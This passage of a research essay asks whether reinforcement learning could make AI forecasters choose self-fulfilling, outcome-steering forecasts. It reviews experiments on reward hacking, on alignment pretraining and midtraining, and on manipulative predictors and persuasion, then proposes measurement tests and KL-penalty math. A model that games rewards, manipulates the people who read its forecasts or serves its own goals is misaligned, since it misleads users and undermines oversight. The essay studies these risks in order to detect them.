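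The same method worked when the association was new. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Models that read these and then learned to cheat were markedly more likely to reason this way about ethical questions, while neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. If this pattern holds for forecasting, the effect of new documents depends heavily on what the model already associates with forecasting questions. A few stories about influential prophets probably won't displace an established habit of reasoning from base rates. But if the model already associates successful forecasters with making their forecasts come true, documents that contradict this may not break the link.

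### Documents about good and bad AI systems

Those experiments started from models that had already been trained on most of the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, which let them control the text about AI throughout training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

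The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

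| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about bad behaviour had some influence, since removing discussion of AI lowered the rate in both sets of questions. Adding more bad examples had much less effect, raising the rate by six points on the questions the documents matched and not at all on the others. Good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to situations the documents had not covered.

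Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model with the good examples, so the influence of the good examples survived post-training. The harm from the extra bad examples did not last, and the model with those examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text.

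Further training may weaken the protection that post-training gives. A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that additional, harmless fine-tuning moved the models back toward the rates they had before post-training. Training a model on questions about elections and share prices also seems harmless and could have the same effect, though the experiment used neither forecasting questions nor reinforcement learning. In the models before post-training, synthetic documents had their largest effect when the researchers added them near the end of training. A developer who adds market commentary in the final stage would therefore be adding it when it has the most influence.

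The result did not transfer well to a larger model with more realistic training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

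On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI systems behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject more prominent, which helped the model learn good behaviour later. Training on stories of forecasters who caused panics could likewise make a model less likely to cause one.

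### How little later training it takes

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary training it takes to undo what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares work out fairly or pick the cheapest crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

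The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. So asking a forecaster whether it would ever choose a number for the effect that number would have is a poor test of whether it does.

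This result suggests that a modest number of neutral, well-calibrated examples in post-training could outweigh everything the model has read about prophets and panics. A small share of training questions on which steering earned a better score could likewise outweigh the sober forecasting text it has read. However, the 2 per cent came from supervised examples that stated the contrary choice outright, whereas reinforcement learning could reward that choice only after the model had sampled it.

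Baines and colleagues also compared descriptions of a behaviour with demonstrations. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 19 per cent of the time without the documents and 53 per cent of the time with documents that included worked examples. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the worked examples with the same amount of general description. Most writing about bank runs is description, whereas a polling memo or a central bank's statement demonstrates the behaviour. A page of memos or statements may therefore influence a model's writing more than a page of history, even though the history explains the effect better.

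### From cheating to forecasting

It is uncertain whether these results apply to forecasting. The documents in these experiments mostly described what Claude or AI systems in general do, and the researchers then addressed the model as an AI system. Financial history is about newspapers, central bank governors and speculators. A model is less likely to treat a story about a central banker as a description of its own behaviour, so training on it should have a weaker effect. The effect may grow as the press begins to cover AI forecasts that move prices, because later models will be trained on that coverage.

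Cheating is also easier to copy than steering. Code that overwrites a test works whenever it runs, but a copy of Draghi's promise lacks his authority. The experiments make it plausible that heavy exposure to one kind of text could double or quadruple a rare behaviour, as it did for Haiku's cheating. But they don't include a baseline rate for steering, so that multiple can't be used to estimate how often steering would occur.

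### The dispute over pure predictors

A model trained on text might also come to steer events without imitation. Some researchers have asked whether a pure predictor, a model that only predicts what comes next, could select its predictions for their effects.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a question of generalisation, as Hudson does, because training on existing text doesn't reward a model for either considering its own influence or ignoring it. The text includes people who consider the effect of their own forecasts when they forecast events, and the model could extend this reasoning to itself.

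Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from old share prices and news, then forecasts a price one year ahead for people who will trade on the answer. If the model takes those trades into account, it may look for a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after people act on it, such as a predicted fall that leads people to sell and so lowers the price. This could happen even if all the traders wanted the price to rise, because each one who hears that it will fall does better by selling. Hubinger and colleagues say only that a model might plausibly reason this way.

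One proposed way to prevent this influence is to ask the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might infer that something very strange had happened in that world. Other AI forecasters there could also still influence events. Users could avoid the influence by asking only about the past, but the forecaster would then lose most of its usefulness.

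Steven Byrnes described a different route in 2019, in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. Self-supervised learning means training a model to fill in hidden parts of its data, as in pretraining. Byrnes observes that to predict the next word well, a model has to form expectations about the longer passage around it. Suppose a model gives "80 per cent" the highest probability as the next words in a report on a bank, then predicts that publishing them would cause a run, which it had rated improbable. It should raise its estimate of a run. A model that makes an inference error might instead lower its probability of writing "80 per cent", because the words lead to an outcome it had rated improbable. It would then be choosing its words partly for their consequences, although it was never rewarded for doing so. The error favours a calm forecast in this example but could favour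 an alarming one in others.

A commenter called interstice replied that gradient descent discourages this, because a word that doesn't match the training text lowers the model's score at that point, no matter how much easier it would have made the rest to predict. Byrnes answered that training rewards general habits, like looking for patterns everywhere and considering the wider context. In a model that had learned enough about its own situation, manipulation could be a side effect of those habits, even without being rewarded directly.

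The two also discussed how a program gets text out of the model. Suppose a model gives "pyrite" a 60 per cent chance of being the answer to a question about solar cells and "nickel" 40 per cent. Under the model, any of 600 equally likely articles could follow "pyrite", but only one could follow "nickel". A program that searches for the most probable complete text will choose "nickel", because that text has a probability of 40 per cent while each pyrite text has 0.1 per cent. The search favours the answer with the more predictable consequences. A program that samples one word at a time will produce "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time. Byrnes accepted this but worried that developers would build systems that search.

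By 2021 he was less concerned. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he called ordinary pretraining "postdictive" because the model predicts text that already exists, which gives it no reward for influence. He now put the reasoning error he had described in a "long boring list of possible reasoning errors" and expected it to disappear during training.

Byrnes kept one warning, about how people use the predictions. In his example, traders secretly watch a model as it learns from share prices. They buy whenever it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a rise keep coming true while its predictions of a fall often fail, so it gradually stops predicting falls. It ends up making self-fulfilling forecasts without planning to and without any information about the traders. Byrnes's remedy is to give the model information about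 what the traders saw and did, so that it can learn the real reason for the rise. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, by John Maxwell, makes a similar point about a predictor that finds a fixed point by accident.

For a pretrained model that simply samples words, interstice's reply seems right, and any steering would come from imitation or an occasional error of reasoning. The reply covers less of what forecasting systems do now, because they write long chains of reasoning before giving a number. In that reasoning, a model can consider how its readers will react, as human forecasters do in the text it learned from. The reply also doesn't cover reinforcement learning on live questions.

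### Filtering the text

If reading about forecasts that steer events makes a model more likely to produce them, developers could remove such writing before pretraining. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who used a list of words and phrases to filter writing about AI out of their pretraining data. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the data. The model trained on the rest chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model. After post-training, its average score across seven tests of general ability was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model.

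The tests that suggested this filtering does little harm measured such things as arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions, and hardly touched the subject that the researchers had removed. A forecaster trained without histories of bank runs would lack knowledge that it needs. Suppose a solvent bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing because its depositors have begun to panic. A model trained on material about balance sheets but not about runs might forecast 5 per cent. If its forecast has no effect on the depositors, the error lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.0625, the square of the 25-point gap. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rigorous filtering can leave a model with very little knowledge of a chosen topic. Developers want that result for dangerous technical knowledge, but here it would make the forecasts less accurate.

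A model that had never read about such forecasts could still steer events unintentionally. If depositors trusted the forecast of 5 per cent, it might calm them and lower the true probability of a run toward 5 per cent. Filtering the training data could make deliberate steering harder, but it would also remove the knowledge a conscientious forecaster needs to notice that a forecast might cause harm. Many forecasting systems also search the web before they answer, so the model could still read about runs at that point.

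Forecasts meant to steer events would also be difficult to filter out of the training data. A word list can easily find the names of AI systems, but phrase searches miss many attempts to steer, such as polling memos. Filtering out text that contains "bank run" or "bandwagon effect" would also delete economics writing on how to forecast accurately when the public reacts to the forecast.

Adding text may work better than removing it. In the from-scratch experiment, documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Many of those documents showed an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. Similar documents for forecasting would show forecasters who see that their forecast could start a run and then report it honestly, give separate forecasts for each possible response, or decline to publish. The experiments by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues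 give reason to doubt that the effect would last through much reinforcement learning.

A narrower filter could keep the histories and remove some of the demonstrations, such as polling memos and short sellers' reports. If demonstrations shape behaviour more than descriptions do, this would make the model less likely to imitate such forecasts while preserving most of its knowledge of them. The model would still lose some knowledge, because a forecaster learns how far to discount a campaign's polls partly by reading campaign memos.

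## How often would a language model sample a steering forecast?

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models make steering forecasts. The closest work concerns prediction markets. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a published probability can change what donors, journalists and campaign staff do, but notes that researchers can't yet separate this effect from the effects of polls and news that arrive at the same time. But researchers have measured how people respond to machine forecasts and how often models try to persuade people without being told to.

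### The parts of the rate

An observer can detect deliberate steering in a rollout only if the reasoning mentions the forecast's effect on readers. The model must also change its number or wording because of that effect, and the changed forecast must influence enough readers to move the outcome toward it. Suppose 1 per cent of rollouts mention this effect, 10 per cent of those change the forecast to exploit it, and 20 per cent of the changed forecasts would move the outcome. Detectable deliberate steering would then occur in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 of all rollouts, or 2 in 10,000.

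Those figures are invented, and nobody appears to have published real ones for the first two steps. A rollout that mentions readers may also be harmless. For example, a model might notice that a forecast of 40 per cent would alarm a bank's depositors, and so give separate forecasts for a calm public and an alarmed one. It might instead publish 5 per cent to calm the depositors. If that worked, the low forecast would also be deliberate steering, even if it was meant kindly.

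Most steering forecasts may involve no such reasoning. If 2 per cent of the rollouts that never mention readers would also move the outcome, they add 198 steering forecasts in every 10,000 rollouts, about a hundred times as many as the deliberate ones. In that case, counting only the rollouts that state an intention to steer would miss nearly all the steering.

The rate also depends on how far a forecast must move the outcome to count as steering. When readers' reactions make a forecast more likely to come true, any number that differs from what they already believed moves the outcome slightly, so almost every rollout would count without a threshold. A threshold of one percentage point would exclude the trivial cases. On questions about earthquakes, the rate is zero because forecasts can't cause or prevent them.

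### Steering by mistake

An overconfident forecast can steer events, just as a calculated one can. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for only a probability on each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions. On average, the models' probabilities were 7 to 14 percentage points too high. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which would have made the models look more accurate than they were.

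The models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of a human crowd. A reader who checks one model's forecast against another's may therefore be influenced in the same direction by both. The systems that now match superforecasters are much better forecasters than these models. Those systems' errors are probably smaller but may still be correlated.

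A mistaken forecast matters more the further readers move toward it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course make numerical forecasts for an imaginary city, such as the number of applications for a grant, then revise them if they wished after seeing a recommendation. When the recommendation was labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant, participants moved 55 per cent of the way toward it with all rounds pooled, and 41 per cent with results averaged person by person. When it was labelled as coming from a human expert, the figures were 55 and 44 per cent. The researchers chose all the recommendations in advance, so the experiment shows the effect of the label and the number, but not of text written by a model.

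Suppose depositors correctly put a bank's chance of failing at 10 per cent, and a model mistakenly forecasts 40 per cent. If the depositors move 40 per cent of the way towards the forecast, they now believe 22 per cent. If each ten points of added belief raise the true chance by three points, that chance rises to 13.6 per cent. The model has steered by 3.6 points, although its forecast took no account of its readers. If only a tenth of the depositors see the forecast, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the chance rises by about a third of a point.

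The mistaken forecast still receives a poor average Brier reward of −0.19, compared with −0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 per cent. A reward for accuracy would therefore not favour every steering forecast. To estimate the danger from training, a researcher needs the rate of steering forecasts that the reward would favour, as well as the overall rate.

### How far people follow a forecast

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave people a chatbot to consult while forecasting six quantities, including the dollar's exchange rate with the rouble. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4-Turbo to follow the methods of superforecasters and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Among the 991 participants in the analysis, both GPT-4-Turbo groups made errors 24 to 28 per cent smaller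 than the control group's.

The overconfident chatbot's forecast of how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean in December 2023 was almost six times the true figure. Its users were still about as accurate on that question as the control group, which hints that many of them didn't simply copy its forecast. The study measured users' accuracy rather than how far they moved toward the chatbot's number, so it can't provide a weight like Liu and Sinchaisri's.

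People also have to see a forecast before it can influence them. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the AI's recommendation, they revealed it in about half of the rounds. With a ten-character code, they did so in about a quarter. Of the 69 participants, 20 never revealed it in a round that required a code.

A good record may raise people's confidence in a machine less than it raises their confidence in a person. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports an online experiment with 900 people that attributed identical sequences of successes and failures to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's confidence most when they thought the forecaster was human.

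Spiro looked for influence outside the laboratory in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts later moved toward the language models' forecasts, but the models were often right, and the crowd was moving toward the truth anyway. After allowing for that, Spiro estimates that the crowd moved 2.3 per cent of the way from its old forecast to the models', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.3 per cent. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used forecasts that models made in 2025, which nobody on Metaculus could have seen in early 2023.

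Naito and Shirado (2026) found in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* that a prediction can come true without anyone arguing for it. They offered people two boxes. One held $1. The other held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41 per cent took only the second box, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had decided its contents.

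In a later version, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The supposed AI made the same prediction about a person in every round, whatever they chose, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. The rise came from people who were always predicted to take both boxes. They kept finding the second box empty, which gave them a reason to take both. The prediction influenced people partly by determining their payoffs, much as a forecast of a bank run can lead even a depositor who doubts it to withdraw money.

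### Numbers, reasons and reports

How much a forecasting system can persuade depends on what it outputs. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), written with the forecasting company Mantic, describes a system whose output leaves little room for persuasion. The model writes its reasoning and then specifies several scenarios for when an event might happen, each with a weight and a spread of dates. Suppose the event is a bank failing before a deadline. The model might give a weight of 0.3 to a rapid decline, in which the bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing in time, and 0.7 to a slow decline, in which the chance is 10 per cent. The software combines these into a forecast of 34 per cent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1).

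If Mantic publishes only that figure, its readers see none of the model's writing. The model could still steer by giving more weight to the rapid decline, but not through rhetoric. If Mantic also published the reasoning, the model could steer through rhetoric too.

Adding reasons makes people somewhat more likely to follow a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

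People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style gave a similar but less certain increase, and the extreme style gave a smaller one. Differences between the four conditions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the model. Much of the increase came when the model was wrong, so people were about as accurate with explanations as without them. This suggests that a forecaster could steer at least as well with a mild explanation of a mistaken forecast as with an impassioned one.

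The amount of detail may matter more than the tone. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people classified news articles before and after seeing a GPT model's answer. They were about three times as likely to change their decision after a detailed explanation as after a brief one. But judging a news article is quite different from deciding whether to withdraw savings, and neither experiment involved an event the participants could affect.

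In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, their agreement moved 9.4 points further with a persuasive conversation than without one. A static 200-word message, which is closer to a published forecast, moved people by about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect.

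Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. This moved people 27 per cent more than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while appeals to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The report that FutureSearch's system wrote for Alexander was heavily sourced, so it had the feature that worked best in these experiments, although nothing suggests that the system was trying to persuade him. He also asked Preseen's system the same question about colds, and it answered 8.8 per cent, close to FutureSearch's 7. A second opinion like that would probably make the report more convincing, even if the two systems agreed only because they shared an error.

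These results probably overstate the effect of a forecasting report. The models argued for one side, as instructed, while a good forecasting report also covers the evidence against its conclusion. People may also change a political opinion more readily than they move their money. On the other hand, the most recent models in the experiments were GPT-4.5 and versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether newer models would persuade better.

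Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well a chatbot persuades people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The effects on support for a $1,500 monthly payment were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

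The quiet version had little chance to work, because 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A forecasting system doesn't have that problem, since someone who asks whether a bank will fail has already raised the subject. A requested forecast resembles the open conversation in that respect, though it is usually shorter and the model isn't instructed to change the reader's mind.

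### Persuasion without instructions

Estimates of how often models persuade people unasked range from almost never to almost always, largely because researchers define persuasion differently. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (*Spontaneous Persuasion*, 2026) simulated conversations between users and five models on subjects such as marketing, politics and mental health. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 human replies on Reddit. But they count logical argument as a persuasive technique, and it appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies. By that definition, nearly any forecast that gives reasons is persuasive, so we can infer little about steering from the models' high rate.

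*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how models described sponsored and unsponsored books. When instructed to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones. Without a persuasive goal, they described both similarly. A model that recommends a book in neutral terms probably has no hidden preference for selling it, and a model asked for a forecast may likewise have no preference about the outcome.

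Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, used a narrower definition and found that how often a model tried to persuade depended heavily on the subject. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, statements that a simulated user disbelieved, and checked whether it argued for them without being instructed to. It did so for 91 per cent of uncontroversial facts, 59 per cent of harmless opinions, about 23 per cent of conspiracy theories and none of the plainly harmful statements.

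The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 truthful arguments for harmless claims. It now argued for 59 per cent of the conspiracy theories and 4 per cent of the harmful statements. Fine-tuning a forecaster to write convincing reports might similarly make it write persuasive forecasts more often on subjects the training examples didn't cover. But the study used one small model and counted attempts to persuade without testing whether they changed anyone's mind.

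*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence decisions about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure how often a forecaster tries to steer events separately from how often those attempts would succeed. The study can't show how often a forecaster would try, because even the version of Gemini without instructions to manipulate had a covert goal.

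### A feasible test

Researchers could measure the prior rate by giving a model private and public versions of the same forecasting questions. The questions would range from events that readers can influence, such as bank runs and primary elections, to events that they can't, such as earthquakes. The researchers would tell the model in the private version that nobody will see its answer until the event has resolved, and in the public version that a newspaper will print its forecast and reasons on tomorrow's front page. They should otherwise use the model, search tools and prompts that the developer will use when reinforcement learning begins, since a different set-up could have a different rate.

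A gap between the private and public numbers wouldn't by itself prove deliberate steering, because an honest forecaster would also allow for readers' reactions. Some questions could therefore specify how readers will react. In the opening section's example with one self-fulfilling forecast, the honest public answer is 70 per cent, but 85 per cent earns the best expected Brier reward. Public answers near 70 per cent would suggest an honest correction for readers' reactions, while a cluster near 85 would suggest that the model was choosing the number for its effect. The researchers could test the wording by comparing the reasons in private and public rollouts that give the same probability.

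A second model could grade the reasoning in each rollout, recording whether it mentions readers, predicts how they will react, and changes the forecast as a result. People would need to check these grades, because a grader that wrongly flags one clean rollout in 1,000 would report about ten false cases in 10,000. Human graders would also disagree about some cases. When two of Poungpeth and colleagues' annotators labelled persuasive techniques independently, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.60 when rare techniques counted as much as common ones.

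Suppose the grader finds no deliberate steering in 10,000 rollouts. If the true rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so this is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. If the grader catches only 60 per cent of real cases, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a company that produced a million forecasts a day would produce 300 deliberate steering forecasts a day. Whether reinforcement learning would sample something so rare depends on how many rollouts it uses.

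The bound can also be far too low if the rollouts come from only a few questions. Suppose researchers draw 100 rollouts on each of 100 questions, and the model always steers on some questions and never on others. They then have only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 3 per cent. Many rollouts per question help measure how the rate varies between questions, but only a wide range of questions can show how common the ones on which the model steers are.

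Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to detect behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. They would write a steering answer themselves and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The result for any one exact answer will be tiny, since 40 tokens with a probability of 50 per cent each give about one in a trillion, and it excludes the many other ways the model could word the same forecast. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the public version of a question raises the probability of the steering answer relative to that of an honest answer of similar length.

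Researchers can also use short openings to estimate the rate. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning its reasoning with "If depositors see this", and 5 per cent of the rollouts sampled from that point steer deliberately. The overall rate of deliberate steering is then at least 5 in 10 million, since other openings would add to it. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which researchers have for open models such as gpt-oss-120b, the one that Mantic trained.

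Researchers could test whether the forecasts change people's behavior by showing them to players of a game based on Diamond and Dybvig's bank, with real money at stake. Some groups would see a forecast sampled from the model and others would see none. Detecting a one-point change in the bank's failure rate directly would take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers could instead measure how each forecast changes the number of withdrawals and use the rules of the game to calculate the effect on the failure rate.

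## What does a KL penalty do to a rare forecast that scores well?

Suppose a test like the one just described finds one steering forecast in 10,000 rollouts. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could leave that rate almost unchanged or make nearly every forecast a steering one. The result depends mainly on how much reward steering adds and on the KL coefficient β. If training fully achieves its objective, a short formula gives the final rate.

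### The objective and its best solution

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to a complete answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. Let r(y) be the answer's average reward over the outcomes that might follow. The developer trains the model to maximise

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the divergence is

KL(π, π₀) = sum over all answers of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

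Suppose 1 in 100 of the reference policy's answers steer events, and training raises that share to a half without changing anything else. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. If each steering answer earns 0.16 more reward than an ordinary one, the average reward rises by about 0.08. The change lowers the objective at β = 0.1, where the penalty is about 0.16, but raises it at β = 0.02, where the penalty is about 0.03.

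To find the best possible set of probabilities, put everything into one sum:

objective = sum of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), it can move inside the logarithm:

objective = −β × sum of π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper set of probabilities:

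π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The best solution therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls this solution the "reward-tilted reference".

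Z cancels in a comparison of two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If one earns more, training multiplies its odds against the other by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward and can be very large when β is small.

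The bank example in Oesterheld and colleagues' model illustrates both effects. The honest calm and honest alarming forecasts earn the same reward, so if the reference policy gives the calm one 50 times as often, the optimal policy under the penalty does too. But a forecast that a run is certain earns 0.024 more than the best calm forecast. At β = 0.005, the optimal policy's odds of giving it rather than the best calm forecast are about 120 times the reference policy's.

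Only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. The figures below use the plain Brier reward, which runs from −1 to 0.

### Strong and weak steering

In the opening section's example, a forecast that moves an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward from −0.25 to −0.09, a gain of 0.16. Assume that a newspaper publishes every sampled forecast and that each has its own outcome, as if the month were rerun for every rollout. (In practice, rollouts on a question often share one outcome, which changes the calculation, as a later section explains.) The odds of steering then rise by a factor of exp(0.16/β), which is about 5 at β = 0.1, about 3,000 at β = 0.02, and about 8 × 10^13 at β = 0.005.

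The table applies these factors to three prior rates. It shows the share of forecasts that steer in the best solution.

| Prior rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.005 | β at which half of forecasts steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 97% | nearly 100% | 0.035 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 23% | nearly 100% | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 0.012 |

The last column comes from setting the odds of steering to 1. If the prior rate is s, the odds start at s/(1 − s), so

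β = gain / ln((1 − s) / s)

For a prior rate of 1 in 10,000, the logarithm is 9.21, and 0.16/9.21 is 0.017.

Most forecasts have much less influence. Suppose publication moves the probability only from 0.50 to 0.55. The gain is 0.0025, and even β = 0.005 raises the odds of steering by a factor of only 1.65. A prior rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1.65 in 10,000, and β would have to fall to about 0.0003 for half of the forecasts to steer. For an event that starts at an even chance, the gain is the square of the shift, so a shift eight times as large gives 64 times the gain.

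Steering improves the score more when an event is already likely or unlikely than when it is evenly balanced, and the formula magnifies the difference. At β = 0.005, raising an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds that the model gives the steering forecast by about 7, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies them by 1.2 million. A test of steering that used only evenly balanced questions would therefore miss the cases where training has the strongest effect.

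### Why rarity gives little protection

The prior rate enters the formula for β only through its logarithm. Cutting the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 halves the β at which steering takes over, so it offers no more protection than halving the gain or doubling β. At β = 0.005, the prior rate would have to be below about 1 in 80 trillion to keep strong steering under half of all forecasts.

The influence of pretraining text is easiest to see at intermediate values of β. In the experiments on cheating, documents about a cheating Claude made the rarest form of cheating about four times as common. If other text likewise raised strong steering from 1 to 4 in 10,000 forecasts before training with the penalty, the share of forecasts that steer strongly after that training would rise from 23 to 54 per cent at β = 0.02. Lowering β from 0.020 to 0.017 would have the same effect. At β = 0.1 the final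 share would also quadruple, but only to 0.2 per cent, and at β = 0.005 nearly every forecast would steer at either starting rate.

Pretraining text could have a more lasting influence on the direction of steering than on its frequency. A forecast that moves an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 scores the same as one that moves it to 0.1, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two. If the training text led the model to steer toward alarm nine times as often as toward calm, it would still do so after reinforcement learning, even if steering had gone from one forecast in 10,000 to almost all of them.

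The formula applies to each question separately, so an average prior rate can be misleading. Suppose the prior rate of steering is 1 in 100 on 1 per cent of questions and zero on the rest, which averages to 1 in 10,000. At β = 0.02, 97 per cent of forecasts on the susceptible questions would steer, but that is only about 1 per cent of all forecasts, compared with 23 per cent if the prior rate were 1 in 10,000 on every question. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit learned on some questions could spread to others.

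### Many wordings and impossible answers

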